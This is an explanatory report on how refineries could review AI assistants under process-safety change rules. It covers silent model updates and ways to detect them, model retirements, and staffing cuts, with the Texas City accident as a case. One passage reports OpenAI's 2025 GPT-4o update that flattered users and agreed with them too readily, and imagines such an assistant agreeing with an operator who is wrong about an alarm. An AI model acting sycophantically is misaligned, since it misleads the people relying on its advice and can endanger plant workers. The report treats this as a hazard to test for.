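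One interlock was supposed to keep the waste out until the vessel was hot enough, and another until liquid was circulating. The programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed, and the operators bypassed the temperature interlock. Some operators were used to doing this because the heater reached only about 130°C and they relied on the reaction to supply the last few degrees. The American version of IEC 61511 requires a key or password for such bypasses. The new system had passwords, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome interlocks. In 2005, a hazard analysis team noted that operators could make "unauthorized program changes" in the old system but did not recommend restricting their access.

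Bypassing the interlock had thus become an ordinary way to start the unit, although managers did not know about it and the hazard analysis assumed the interlock was working. Unofficial chatbot use could become a habit in the same way, solving a daily problem without anyone thinking of it as a change.

The case involves no AI, and too much else went wrong to say how much the new screens contributed. But the board listed inadequate training on the new control system among the causes, which is a good reason to review changes to what operators see as well as to what the software can control.

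### US rules in late 2026

New federal rules are unlikely to settle the uncertain cases soon. OSHA asked for information on modernising its process safety rule in December 2013. It completed a small-business review in 2016 and held a public meeting in October 2022, according to SAFTENG's *OSHA’s progress in revising the PSM Standard*. In September 2025 the agency moved the project to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The project was still on that list in the July 2026 agenda. OSHA expects no new regulatory action on such items within 12 months, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*. The 1992 list of changes will therefore probably stand until at least mid-2027, and at this pace much longer.

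OSHA does plan to revise a different rule, on lockout/tagout, which protects workers from machinery that starts up or releases energy during repairs. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reported in July that the agency meant to publish a proposal by November 2026, and that it would likely include computer-based controls. The revision would not affect when a plant has to review a change.

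The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel regulation, the Risk Management Program, meant to prevent accidental releases that could harm people outside the plant. Its section on change review, *Management of change* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has nearly the same wording as OSHA's paragraph (l), so the five cases would have much the same outcomes under it.

The EPA expanded the programme in 2024, but on 24 February 2026 it proposed to realign the programme with OSHA's rule and rescind or modify most of the 2024 changes to accident prevention (EPA, 2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* points out that this would alter several duties scheduled to begin in May 2027. The comment period closed on 11 May, and in August Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Because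 the EPA is cutting requirements, it seems unlikely to add one for AI.

No known OSHA or EPA statement or citation applies change review to an AI tool. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a thorough search of inspection records might find one. A citation might not mention AI. Fairfax told inspectors to consider citing any employer that changes one of the five listed items without written procedures for managing the change, so an inspector who found an unreviewed assistant could cite an unreviewed change to equipment or procedures.

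OSHA could clarify when adopting an AI assistant triggers a review without writing a new rule, by publishing an interpretation letter as it did for safety instrumented systems in 2000. It could explain, for example, that an assistant which advises on alarms changes the plant's operating procedures even if nobody has rewritten them. But interpretation letters cannot create new obligations, so OSHA could not use one to require a review each time an engineer consults a chatbot.

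## Can a plant tell when its supplier has changed the model?

A plant can review a model update only if it knows the update has happened. If the supplier gives no notice, the only clue is the tool's answers, and a language model's answers vary from day to day even when the model has not changed. Researchers have found cheap tests that often detect a change, but these tests do not show whether the advice has become more dangerous. The evidence comes mostly from developers' accounts of their own mistakes and from experiments on general chat and coding services, and none of it comes from plants.

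### What can change under the same name

People usually take "a model update" to mean new weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. A tool can also change in at least five other ways while its name stays the same:

| What changes | How it could affect the refinery's assistant | Does pinning the model version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained model stops suggesting that operators check a second instrument | Yes, until the supplier retires the version |
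| System prompt | A new instruction to be brief removes the reasons behind a recommendation | No |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks questions about toxic gas | No |
| Serving software | A faulty server garbles some of the answers | No |
| Document index | After engineers rebuild the index, the search finds an old procedure first | No |
| The plant itself | The refinery switches to a heavier crude oil, and records of past upsets become a poor guide | No |

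In the last row, the software stays the same. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, because the new data no longer resemble the data it was trained on. Pinning could even prolong this drift by keeping a model that fits the old conditions. The plant should know about the new crude, since its own staff ordered it, but reviewers would also have to ask which AI tools depend on the old one.

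Pinning may not determine which model handles each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passes some tasks to a smaller and cheaper model called Haiku. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports user complaints that this happened more often than they expected and that they could see it only in the detailed logs. A plant would therefore want its supplier to name every model the assistant uses.

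### Developers' accounts of bad updates

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a sycophantic version, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version anyway.

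By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Sycophancy would be dangerous in a control room, and neutral test questions would probably not reveal it. An operator who is tired of an alarm might type, "The high-level alarm is false again, isn't it?" A sycophantic assistant would tend to agree. A plant's regression test should therefore include some leading questions in which the operator is confident and wrong.

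Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August and September 2025 although nobody had meant to change them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and hardware that run the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
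- A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted some answers from three models. It lasted four days for two of them and about nine for Sonnet 4.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the hardware, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its running notice about the incident, dates the first Sonnet 4 fault from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic opened the incident only in early September, after a small share of customers had been getting worse answers for about four weeks. It thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. The faults affected Anthropic's own apps and the API, through which other companies build on Claude, and pinning a dated version of Sonnet 4 would not have protected a supplier.

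Anthropic had a different kind of trouble in spring 2026, when it changed the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
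| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| System prompt told the model to keep its answers short | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one test |

Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product, so it was not a silent update. The third closely resembles the earlier example of a supplier that asks for short answers. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks without finding a problem, and found the 3% drop only after it ran broader tests in response to the complaints. The API was unaffected this time, so an industrial supplier that built its own assistant on it would have escaped all three changes, though it could easily make similar mistakes in its own software.

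Users again helped find the faults. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation, and neither staff use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in that audit, but the symptoms match. Programmers can do this kind of analysis because they use the tool all day and keep records. A refinery unit with four serious upsets a year would have almost no records to analyse on the questions that matter most.

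### When an update skips the customer's tests

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows how a supplier can bypass a customer's staged testing even when the contract and settings appear to allow for that testing. CrowdStrike's Falcon software checks Windows computers for attacks. Customers could run the newest version of the program or stay one or two versions behind, so a cautious company could let others find the bugs first.

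CrowdStrike also sent out frequent small files that described new attacks for the program to detect. Customers' version settings did not apply to these files, so a customer that had deliberately stayed two versions behind got them at the same time as everyone else. One such file made the program read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, a bug in its own checking software had let the file through. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and staff had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over them.

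The CrowdStrike failure did not involve AI, but an AI assistant is also likely to have some updates that customers can delay and others that they cannot. The supplier may offer to pin the model while continuously updating filters and prompts, perhaps for good security reasons. A bad filter would be harder to notice than the CrowdStrike failure, which stopped computers, because the assistant would keep answering.

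### Detecting a change from outside

The best-known early experiment on changes in the models behind ChatGPT is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same eight tasks. One task asked the models to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had largely stopped showing its reasoning, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four.

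The accuracy figures are easy to misread. The June version of GPT-4 classified nearly every number as composite (not prime), which gives a score of about 50% on a test where half the numbers are composite. The published breakdown implies that it would have scored about 2% on a test of only primes and nearly 100% on a test of only composites. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the first version of the study, which used only primes, on these grounds. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that this did not prove a loss of ability. The coding task has a similar weakness because it counted an answer as a failure if stray formatting stopped the code from running.

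The criticism is fair, but a plant has to worry about behaviour. If an assistant can still diagnose a stuck transmitter but no longer gives its reasons unless someone rephrases the question, the operator has less to check. The bigger limitation is that OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different. The experiment shows how much an update can change, but not how often suppliers update models without telling customers.

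*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined whether commercial services ran the model they named. The researchers chose Meta's Llama models because Meta publishes the weights, which let them run the originals themselves. They sent the same 20 to 25 prompts to the original and to each service, collected an average of ten answers per prompt, and compared the answers character by character. If answers from the two sources differed more than repeated answers from one source did, the service had probably altered something. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services from nine companies failed the test.

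A failed test does not reveal the cause. A common suspect is quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing costs. Nor does the size of the difference say much about quality. On a coding task, it accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between services. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

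The method may also miss changes. In the researchers' own simulations it typically caught 77.4% of alterations. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) repeated the test on quantised versions of smaller models and usually detected about 5% of them, and never more than 20%. The reason for the difference is not obvious. A plant should not treat a pass as proof that the model is unchanged.

Later tests are much cheaper and can run continuously. Before a language model produces each piece of text, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some services report the highest of these. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they flagged only jumps far outside the normal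 range. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have about a 58% chance of at least one in a year.

The rate of suspected changes varied widely between companies. It was 2.2 a year for services run by Fireworks and 1.9 for those run by Lambda. OpenAI's 19 services had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation, though a true rate of about one change every two years could still produce that result. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which many companies host.

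Nobody outside the companies knows what the changes were. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. A plant without a contractual right to an answer would probably learn no more.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only a model's text output, because only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, reported word probabilities. The researchers searched for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. A small change to the model then makes one of the words disappear from the answers. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public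 notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model with about twice as many parameters. Customers who missed the notice would have seen the old model's name on the new model's answers.

This test works only if the user can set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, close to zero. That is becoming harder. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail. The test also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning.

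### What a refinery could check for itself

A refinery that buys a finished assistant could rarely run these tests, because its operators see a chat window with no probabilities or temperature setting. The supplier may have the access it needs, and the tests cost little. Chauvin and colleagues put hourly monitoring of one service with the probability test at $0.14 a year, and the later text-only test would cost about $0.52. An alarm from either would be a good reason to run the full regression test.

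The refinery could still run a crude check of its own. It might ask the assistant the same 20 questions every night, through the screen operators use, and record each answer's length, the procedure it cites and the first action it recommends. Checking length alone would have caught the change in GPT-4 between March and June 2023. The check would also cover the system prompt, filters and document index, since the questions pass through all of them.

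Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server, as in Anthropic's worst hour, 20 questions have a 97% chance of reaching the faulty server at least once. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%, and the faulty server's answer may still look normal. The check will also produce false alarms, about four a year if it wrongly signals a change on one night in 100. That seems tolerable if each leads only to a second run of the questions.

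The published experiments apply only partly to plant advice, and their findings about what causes a change apply much better than their measurements. A prompt, a server fault or a retrained model can change an assistant for a refinery just as it changes one for programmers. But a fall in accuracy on prime numbers does not predict how an update would affect advice about a distillation column, and the monitoring studies mostly covered inexpensive hosts of published models, which an industrial supplier may avoid.

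Some plant tools are less exposed to a supplier's changes. The answers of an assistant that may only quote approved procedures can change less, although it could still pick the wrong procedure. The alarm-guidance tool at Port Arthur is safer from remote changes because its models work offline. Running the model on the plant's own computers would also prevent most silent updates, provided that the supplier cannot access those computers. It would not prevent drift in the plant or mistakes in the document index.

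Some faults are harder for plants to notice than for chat and coding users. OpenAI and Anthropic found their faults partly because very many people used the products every day and complained. Operators would notice if the assistant's routine answers became strange, but a fault that affects only its advice during an upset could stay hidden until the next upset.

### How long a pinned version lasts

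Pinning works only if the model's name refers to one fixed version, and some names refer instead to whatever the developer currently recommends. On 7 October 2026, for instance, OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest", which follows the newest model in ChatGPT, and advised business customers to use its GPT-6 models for production work instead. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* describes a similar "auto-updated alias" that always points to the latest stable version of a model. A supplier that builds an assistant on such a name accepts every future update in advance, perhaps without telling the plant.

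A supplier can easily lose its pin to a fixed model version by accident. In *Clarification needed*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks about replacing a version of GPT-5 mini from August 2025, which OpenAI will shut down on 11 December 2026. The customer wants to know whether it would be safe to switch to the same name without the date, and which model that name would then refer to. The software might keep working, but a supplier that switched would no longer control when the model changed.

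Fixed versions do not last long either, by the standards of plant equipment. The three developers give different amounts of notice before they retire one:

| Developer | Stated policy | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, or less if safety or compliance requires it | An image model: notice on 2 June, shutdown on 1 December |
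| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September, retirement on 30 November |
| Google | A retirement date for each listed stable model | Imagen 4, an image model: notice on 15 June, shutdown on 17 August |

The periods for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the example comes from its table of upcoming shutdowns. Google's dates come from Google Cloud's list of models and, for Imagen, from a copy of Google's announcements on Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks them. Google can shut down products it calls previews more quickly. On 30 September, Tech Dev Notes recorded a shutdown date of 22 October for three preview video models that previously had none. A plant should probably not rely on a preview for anything important.

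Anthropic now gives much less notice before retiring a model. A 2024 edition of its *Model Deprecations* policy promised at least six months' notice for most models and at least a year of availability from launch. The current edition gives most active models an earliest retirement date about a year after release, but calls these dates tentative. Sonnet 4.5 was available for about 14 months. A refinery that reviewed a Sonnet 4.5 assistant in January 2026 would have needed to move to a new model by the end of November, well before the five-year revalidation of its hazard analysis.

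Sixty days' notice may be too short for the refinery in the earlier example, which needs six weeks to test and authorise an update. The notice goes to the developer's customers, such as the refinery's supplier. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, since Amazon and Google set their own schedules on some services. The supplier then has to adapt the assistant to the new model before the refinery can test it. If that takes 30 days, the refinery has only 30 days left to do six weeks of work.

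Intermediaries can give even less notice. The hosting company DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice before it retires a model, although it may adjust this for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A refinery whose supplier relied on that notice would have to start the two-week regression test on the first day just to finish it in time.

Anthropic's retired models normally return an error once the notice period ends. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the company's automation software that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. In a control room, an error from an assistant is inconvenient but easy to see, and operators can go back to the written procedures. Redirecting requests to another model, as Together AI did, keeps the tool working but puts an untested model in front of the operator. A plant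 would usually do better to insist on the error, as long as it has practised working without the tool.

### Losing the supplier

A supplier may close its whole service, not just retire one version of a model, if the service is no longer profitable. In August 2024, Anyscale, one of the nine companies in that year's study by Gao and colleagues, withdrew the service they had tested. A takeover can be harder for operators to notice, because the new owner may move the assistant to its own model but keep the brand, the screen and the contract. The plant would have to treat the sale itself as a warning and ask what the buyer intends to change.

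A government can also force a change, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

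The designation concerns military supply, so it would probably not affect most refineries directly. A refinery that sells jet fuel to the armed forces, or whose control-system supplier does defence work, might have to find out whether it could keep using an assistant built on Claude. Its lawyers could not have given a firm answer quickly, because two courts reached different conclusions about related designations. A cautious supplier might change models without waiting for an answer, and the refinery would then have a new model for reasons unrelated to safety or performance.

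The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A refinery depends on its supplier's restraint in much the same way, but has far less power than the government to do anything about it.

A refinery can prepare for a forced change by running its regression test in advance on an assistant built on a second developer's model. It would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed, which roughly doubles the work. For a tool that only gives advice, it may be less work to plan on doing without the assistant for the weeks needed to review a replacement properly.

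## Are staffing cuts reviewed together with the tool that prompted them?

An AI tool can work as its reviewers expected and still leave a plant less safe if managers later cut the staff who would have to cope without it. Suppliers sell these tools partly on the promise of smaller crews. Honeywell, for example, said that its agents could widen each operator's responsibilities. If the refinery in the earlier example cut its board operators from three to two a year after approving the assistant, the software change and the staffing change would probably have different owners and separate paperwork. Each review could be sound without anyone asking what two operators would do if the assistant failed.

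Nobody seems to have studied how plants review staffing cuts they make after adopting AI, so the evidence is again indirect. Some of it comes from labour disputes, where both sides have a stake in the outcome.

### OSHA's 2009 memorandum

Under the memorandum of 31 March 2009 from Fairfax, then OSHA's director of enforcement programmes, a staffing change needs review if it changes, or could reasonably be expected to change, one of the five items in paragraph (l) of the US rule. Changes in the number of staff, their experience or the use of contractors can meet this test.

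The memorandum's main example is a cut in the number of operators running a process. Those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the plant has to review the change and perhaps rewrite the procedures for a smaller crew. OSHA also expects the plant to make sure that operations stay safe in "emergency upset conditions" as well as in normal production.

An AI tool makes it less clear, though, that a staffing cut triggers a review. Managers could argue that two operators with an assistant can follow every procedure that three followed without one, so nothing on the list has changed and no review is due. That is true only while the assistant works. An inspector could reply that the refinery now needs a different procedure for upsets when the assistant is down, which changes one of the five items. The inspector's reading seems better, but it depends on somebody considering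 that the assistant might fail before deciding whether the cut needs a review.

Corporate changes with no effect at plant level need no review. The memorandum's example is a change to corporate or administrative staff "whose duties do not relate to operations or maintenance functions". If a company buys an AI tool and cuts its payroll department, paragraph (l) does not apply. A harder case is a clerk at headquarters who keeps the refinery's operating procedures up to date and sends each revision to the assistant's library. The job looks administrative on an organisation chart, but if the company cuts it, the assistant may keep giving an outdated furnace limit. The exclusion depends on duties, so it probably would not cover this clerk.

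A plant that reviews a staffing cut also needs to carry out the review's recommendations. Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation when an employer has reviewed a change in response to a known hazard but has not taken the necessary safety actions in time. For example, a refinery might approve a two-person crew on condition that a third operator is always on call, but never set up the on-call rota.

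### Rules that name organisational change

Some regulators include staffing among the changes that require review. California wrote a separate process safety rule for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, and it took effect in October 2017. A refinery must assess an organisational change in writing before it reduces staffing, lowers job classifications, changes shift lengths or gives employees more responsibilities. The duty covers operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, and emergency response, and it applies to changes that last more than 90 days. The refinery must do the assessment even if its procedures stay the same.

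The 90-day threshold would let a refinery try a two-person crew for two months without an assessment. At the earlier rate of four serious upsets a year, the trial would have about an even chance of including none, and managers might then take the quiet two months as evidence that the smaller crew was safe.

Contra Costa County, which has several refineries on the eastern side of San Francisco Bay, has a similar requirement in its Industrial Safety Ordinance. It also covers contractors in permanent positions and temporary staffing changes made to prepare for a strike, and employers must consult employees and their representatives.

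The county attaches a voluntary industry toolkit to its guidance, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change* (1998). Its eight steps run from describing the change to monitoring it afterwards. Before the reorganisation takes effect, managers check that the agreed safety actions are complete, as in a pre-startup safety review. The plant also chooses early signs of trouble to watch for, which in the refinery example might be unanswered alarms, overtime and the number of times operators ask for help. The toolkit lists new technology among the causes of organisational change, so the link between a tool and a staffing cut was familiar in 1998.

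Britain's approach is broader and less prescriptive. HSE's information sheet *Organisational Change and Major Accident Hazards* (2003) advises major-hazard sites to plan and assess organisational changes as thoroughly as changes to equipment. It separates the risks of the new arrangement from the risks of the transition. This distinction is useful for AI tools because the riskiest period may be the first few months, when the third operator has already left and the other two are still learning when to trust the assistant.

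| Rule or guidance | What brings a staffing cut under review | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's 2009 memorandum | An effect on one of the five listed items | Interpretation of a binding rule |
| California's refinery rule | The cut itself, if it lasts more than 90 days | Binding on refineries |
| Contra Costa County's ordinance | The cut itself, including temporary changes before a strike | Binding on the sites it covers |
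| HSE's information sheet | Any reorganisation that could affect the control of major hazards | Guidance |

None of these clearly requires a single review of the tool and the staffing cut together. A Californian refinery could review the assistant as an equipment change, then have a different team assess the smaller crew a year later. But California requires the later assessment to include an analysis of human factors, which covers staffing levels, the time tasks take and how people interact with machines. A team doing this properly would have to ask how the two operators use the assistant.

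### Texas City

The accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 did more than any other to make staffing a concern for regulators. Operators restarting a unit that makes petrol components overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. A level instrument wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed into a vent system that released it into the open air, where it ignited. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people.

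According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report, one board operator was running three process units that day. Two operators had done this work until the refinery combined their jobs, after BP merged with Amoco and told its refineries in 1999 to cut fixed costs by 25%. By one estimate in the report, running the three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in steady operation. That left an hour and a half for anything unusual, and a start-up requires non-routine work throughout. The display made the job harder because it showed the flow into the tower and the flow out of it on different screens.

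Other cuts had reduced the operators' ability to cope. The refinery's central training department shrank from 28 people in 1997 to eight in 2004, and BP set a target of cutting budgets by another 25% in 2005. Some operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

The board found that the refinery had not effectively assessed how changes to people, policies and the organisation could affect process safety. It recommended that OSHA amend its rule to require a review of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. The 2009 memorandum uses almost the same examples, but it interprets the existing rule rather than amending it.

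No one can know whether a second board operator would have prevented the explosion. The instruments were faulty, the crew was tired, and a second person would have seen the same misleading level reading. But somebody with more time might have noticed that liquid had been going into the tower for hours with almost none coming out. One operator could just about manage the job on a normal day, so a review that looked only at normal days might well have approved the staffing cut.

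Technical changes have received more attention than staffing cuts. In 1998 the Chemical Manufacturers Association wrote that review methods for organisational change were "not as well developed or widely used" as those for plant and equipment. *Management of Change* (Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2007), one of the few academic papers on the problem, draws lessons from staff reductions in the chemical industry. It predates AI assistants, so it does not cover how companies handle cuts that depend on them.

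### Thirty alarms in ten minutes

Two separate reviews can miss the same hazard. Suppose an upset at a refinery sets off 30 alarms in ten minutes, and three board operators share them equally, ten each. The refinery then installs an AI tool that filters out the 60% of alarms that need no response, leaving 12, and later cuts the crew to two.

| Crew | Alarms each if the tool works | Alarms each if the tool fails |
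|---|---|---|
| Three operators | 4 | 10 |
| Two operators | 6 | 15 |

The tool's reviewers look only at the row for three operators. The tool reduces each operator's load from ten alarms to four, and if it fails, the load returns to ten. On this measure the tool can only help, so the reviewers approve it.

The reviewers of the staffing cut look at a normal week, which is reasonable in that more than nine weeks in ten have no serious upset. Suppose the control room gets six alarms an hour in normal running. Even without the tool, the cut raises the load from two alarms an hour per operator to three, which is hardly noticeable. If these reviewers consider an upset but assume the tool is working, they find six alarms per operator, which is better than the original ten. They approve the cut as well.

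Neither review has considered the combined case, where two operators get 15 alarms each. That leaves them 40 seconds per alarm, down from a minute before the changes. ISA-18.2, the alarm management standard, defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, which is more than a person can be expected to handle effectively. The smaller crew is well over that limit, which the original crew had reached but not exceeded.

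The tool doesn't have to fail completely. If *f* is the share of alarms that it filters out, two operators will have no more than ten alarms each as long as

30 × (1 − *f*) / 2 ≤ 10, or *f* ≥ 1/3

In general, the tool has to cut alarms by at least the same percentage as managers cut the crew, or each remaining crew member will have more alarms to handle. A tool that filters 60% of alarms in familiar upsets but only 20% in an unfamiliar one would leave each crew member with 12 alarms in the unfamiliar one. The refinery therefore needs to know how the tool performs in the worst upsets, which a yearly average does not show.

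How often a serious upset coincides with a tool outage depends on whether the two have common causes. If the unit has four serious upsets a year, the tool is down 2% of the time, and the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 12 years. But a power failure or a network fault could both disturb the process and disconnect the tool. If one upset in ten has such a cause, the two operators will face the full load about once every two and a half years.

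The example is simplified. Operators usually look after different equipment, so one may get most of the alarms. Some alarms take five seconds to handle and others ten minutes. The calculation also assumes that the tool never filters out an alarm that mattered. A more realistic version would probably look worse for the smaller crew, because an uneven load is harder to share between two people than among three, but this depends on the unit.

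A joint review has several ways to deal with the problem:

- Managers keep the third operator until the tool has handled an agreed number of real and simulated upsets.
- Another trained operator stays near enough to reach the control room within a few minutes.
- The refinery reduces the feed to the unit whenever the tool is down, so that an upset would develop more slowly.
- Engineers permanently remove the unnecessary alarms from the control system.

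The last option may be the best. If 18 of the 30 alarms need no response, many of them should not be alarms. Engineers could review each one and remove it through ordinary alarm management. The two operators would then have six alarms each, whether or not an AI tool was running. This takes a lot of engineering time, and some alarms matter in one upset but not in another, so a tool might still be useful for the rest.

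The order of the changes matters too, because the staffing cut is harder to reverse than the introduction of the tool. The refinery can switch off a disappointing tool in a minute, but may need a year or more to recruit and train a board operator. Once the third operator has gone, switching off the tool is no longer a safe response to a bad update. Operators who have relied on the tool may also have lost some skill, which would make the 15 alarms harder to handle than one would expect from the arithmetic.

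All three views of AI and change review have some difficulty with this case. A careful plant could find the problem with existing methods, as in the first view, but only if the people reviewing the cut know what the tool's reviewers assumed. Keeping AI out of the safety instrumented system, as in the third view, does not help much because the alarms go to people. The most direct remedy comes from the second view, in which a staffing cut is already a trigger for review. The plant records the crew size as a condition of the tool's approval. It also has to consult that record when it replaces or withdraws the tool, to check whether its present staffing depended on it.

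### Testing a crew against an upset

Britain has had a method for this kind of assessment since 2001, developed for HSE by the consultancy Entec. HSE published it as research report CRR 348/2001, *Assessing the Safety of Staffing Arrangements for Process Operations in the Chemical and Allied Industries*. A team that includes operators chooses several demanding scenarios and works through each to check whether the people on shift could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time.

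The method has two parts. The physical assessment uses yes-or-no questions about a particular scenario, such as whether someone is always watching the process, whether distractions could make an operator miss an alarm, and whether people who have to help can arrive soon enough. The other part rates less tangible factors, such as training, fatigue, teamwork and the management of procedures, on ladders that run from poor practice to good. To assess a staffing cut, a site can apply the method to the present crew and then to the proposed one.

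For the refinery, the obvious scenario is the upset with 30 alarms while the tool is down. The team might find that one operator has to leave the console to phone for help, leaving the other to handle all the alarms alone for two minutes. At a steady rate of three alarms a minute, six more would arrive in that time. Comparing average workloads would not reveal this problem.

The method identifies a crew that is too small for a scenario but does not calculate the right number of operators. Its result depends heavily on which scenarios the team chooses, and a team that assumes the assistant is working in every scenario will probably approve the smaller crew. The Energy Institute, a professional body, published a user guide in 2004 that extended the method to automated plant and equipment. The guide's idea of checking the crew and the automation together also applies well to language models,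 although it was not written for them.

### Dow and the national oil talks

Companies have begun to mention AI and job cuts together, though the connection is often vague. In January 2026 the chemical company Dow announced about 4,500 job cuts as part of a plan that put more emphasis on AI and automation. Dow would not say how many of the cuts were due to AI, and the total does not show how many were plant jobs. For change review, whether the jobs are in the plant or the office matters more than why they were cut. Losing two board operators needs a review even if the reason is purely financial, while losing 200 office workers to AI may not.

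American refinery workers tried to bargain over AI before companies cut staff. The United Steelworkers (USW) negotiates a national "pattern" agreement with one lead company, which other refiners usually follow at their own sites. In late 2025, before the talks began, the chairman of the union's oil bargaining programme, Mike Smith, announced "our intention to bargain over AI", according to OPIS's *US Refineries, Union to Begin Contract Talks in January*. Smith wanted to stop companies from using AI to displace workers or diminish their jobs. The lead company, Marathon Petroleum, said it was committed to productive negotiations but did not answer a question about AI.

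Devdiscourse's *Union extends talks with Marathon, averting strike at refineries* cites people familiar with the talks, who said standards for using AI in the plants were still a sticking point around the end of January, along with healthcare and the cost of living. The union adopted an agreement on 6 February. The Reuters article *Union agrees to US refineries contract, averting nationwide strike* (Seba and Jao, 2026) reports a 15% pay rise over four years and a $2,500 signing bonus, and mentions no terms on AI. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) is hostile to the union's leadership, but its claim that the deal contained no protection against job losses from automation or AI is consistent with the Reuters article. The union may still have won something on AI in local agreements.

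### The lockout at BP Whiting

The national agreement did not settle the dispute at every site, and BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, was one of the exceptions. BP said it had no obligation to follow the agreement's terms. Its contract with USW Local 7-1 expired on 31 January, and on 19 March it locked out about 800 workers after they rejected what it called its last, best and final offer.

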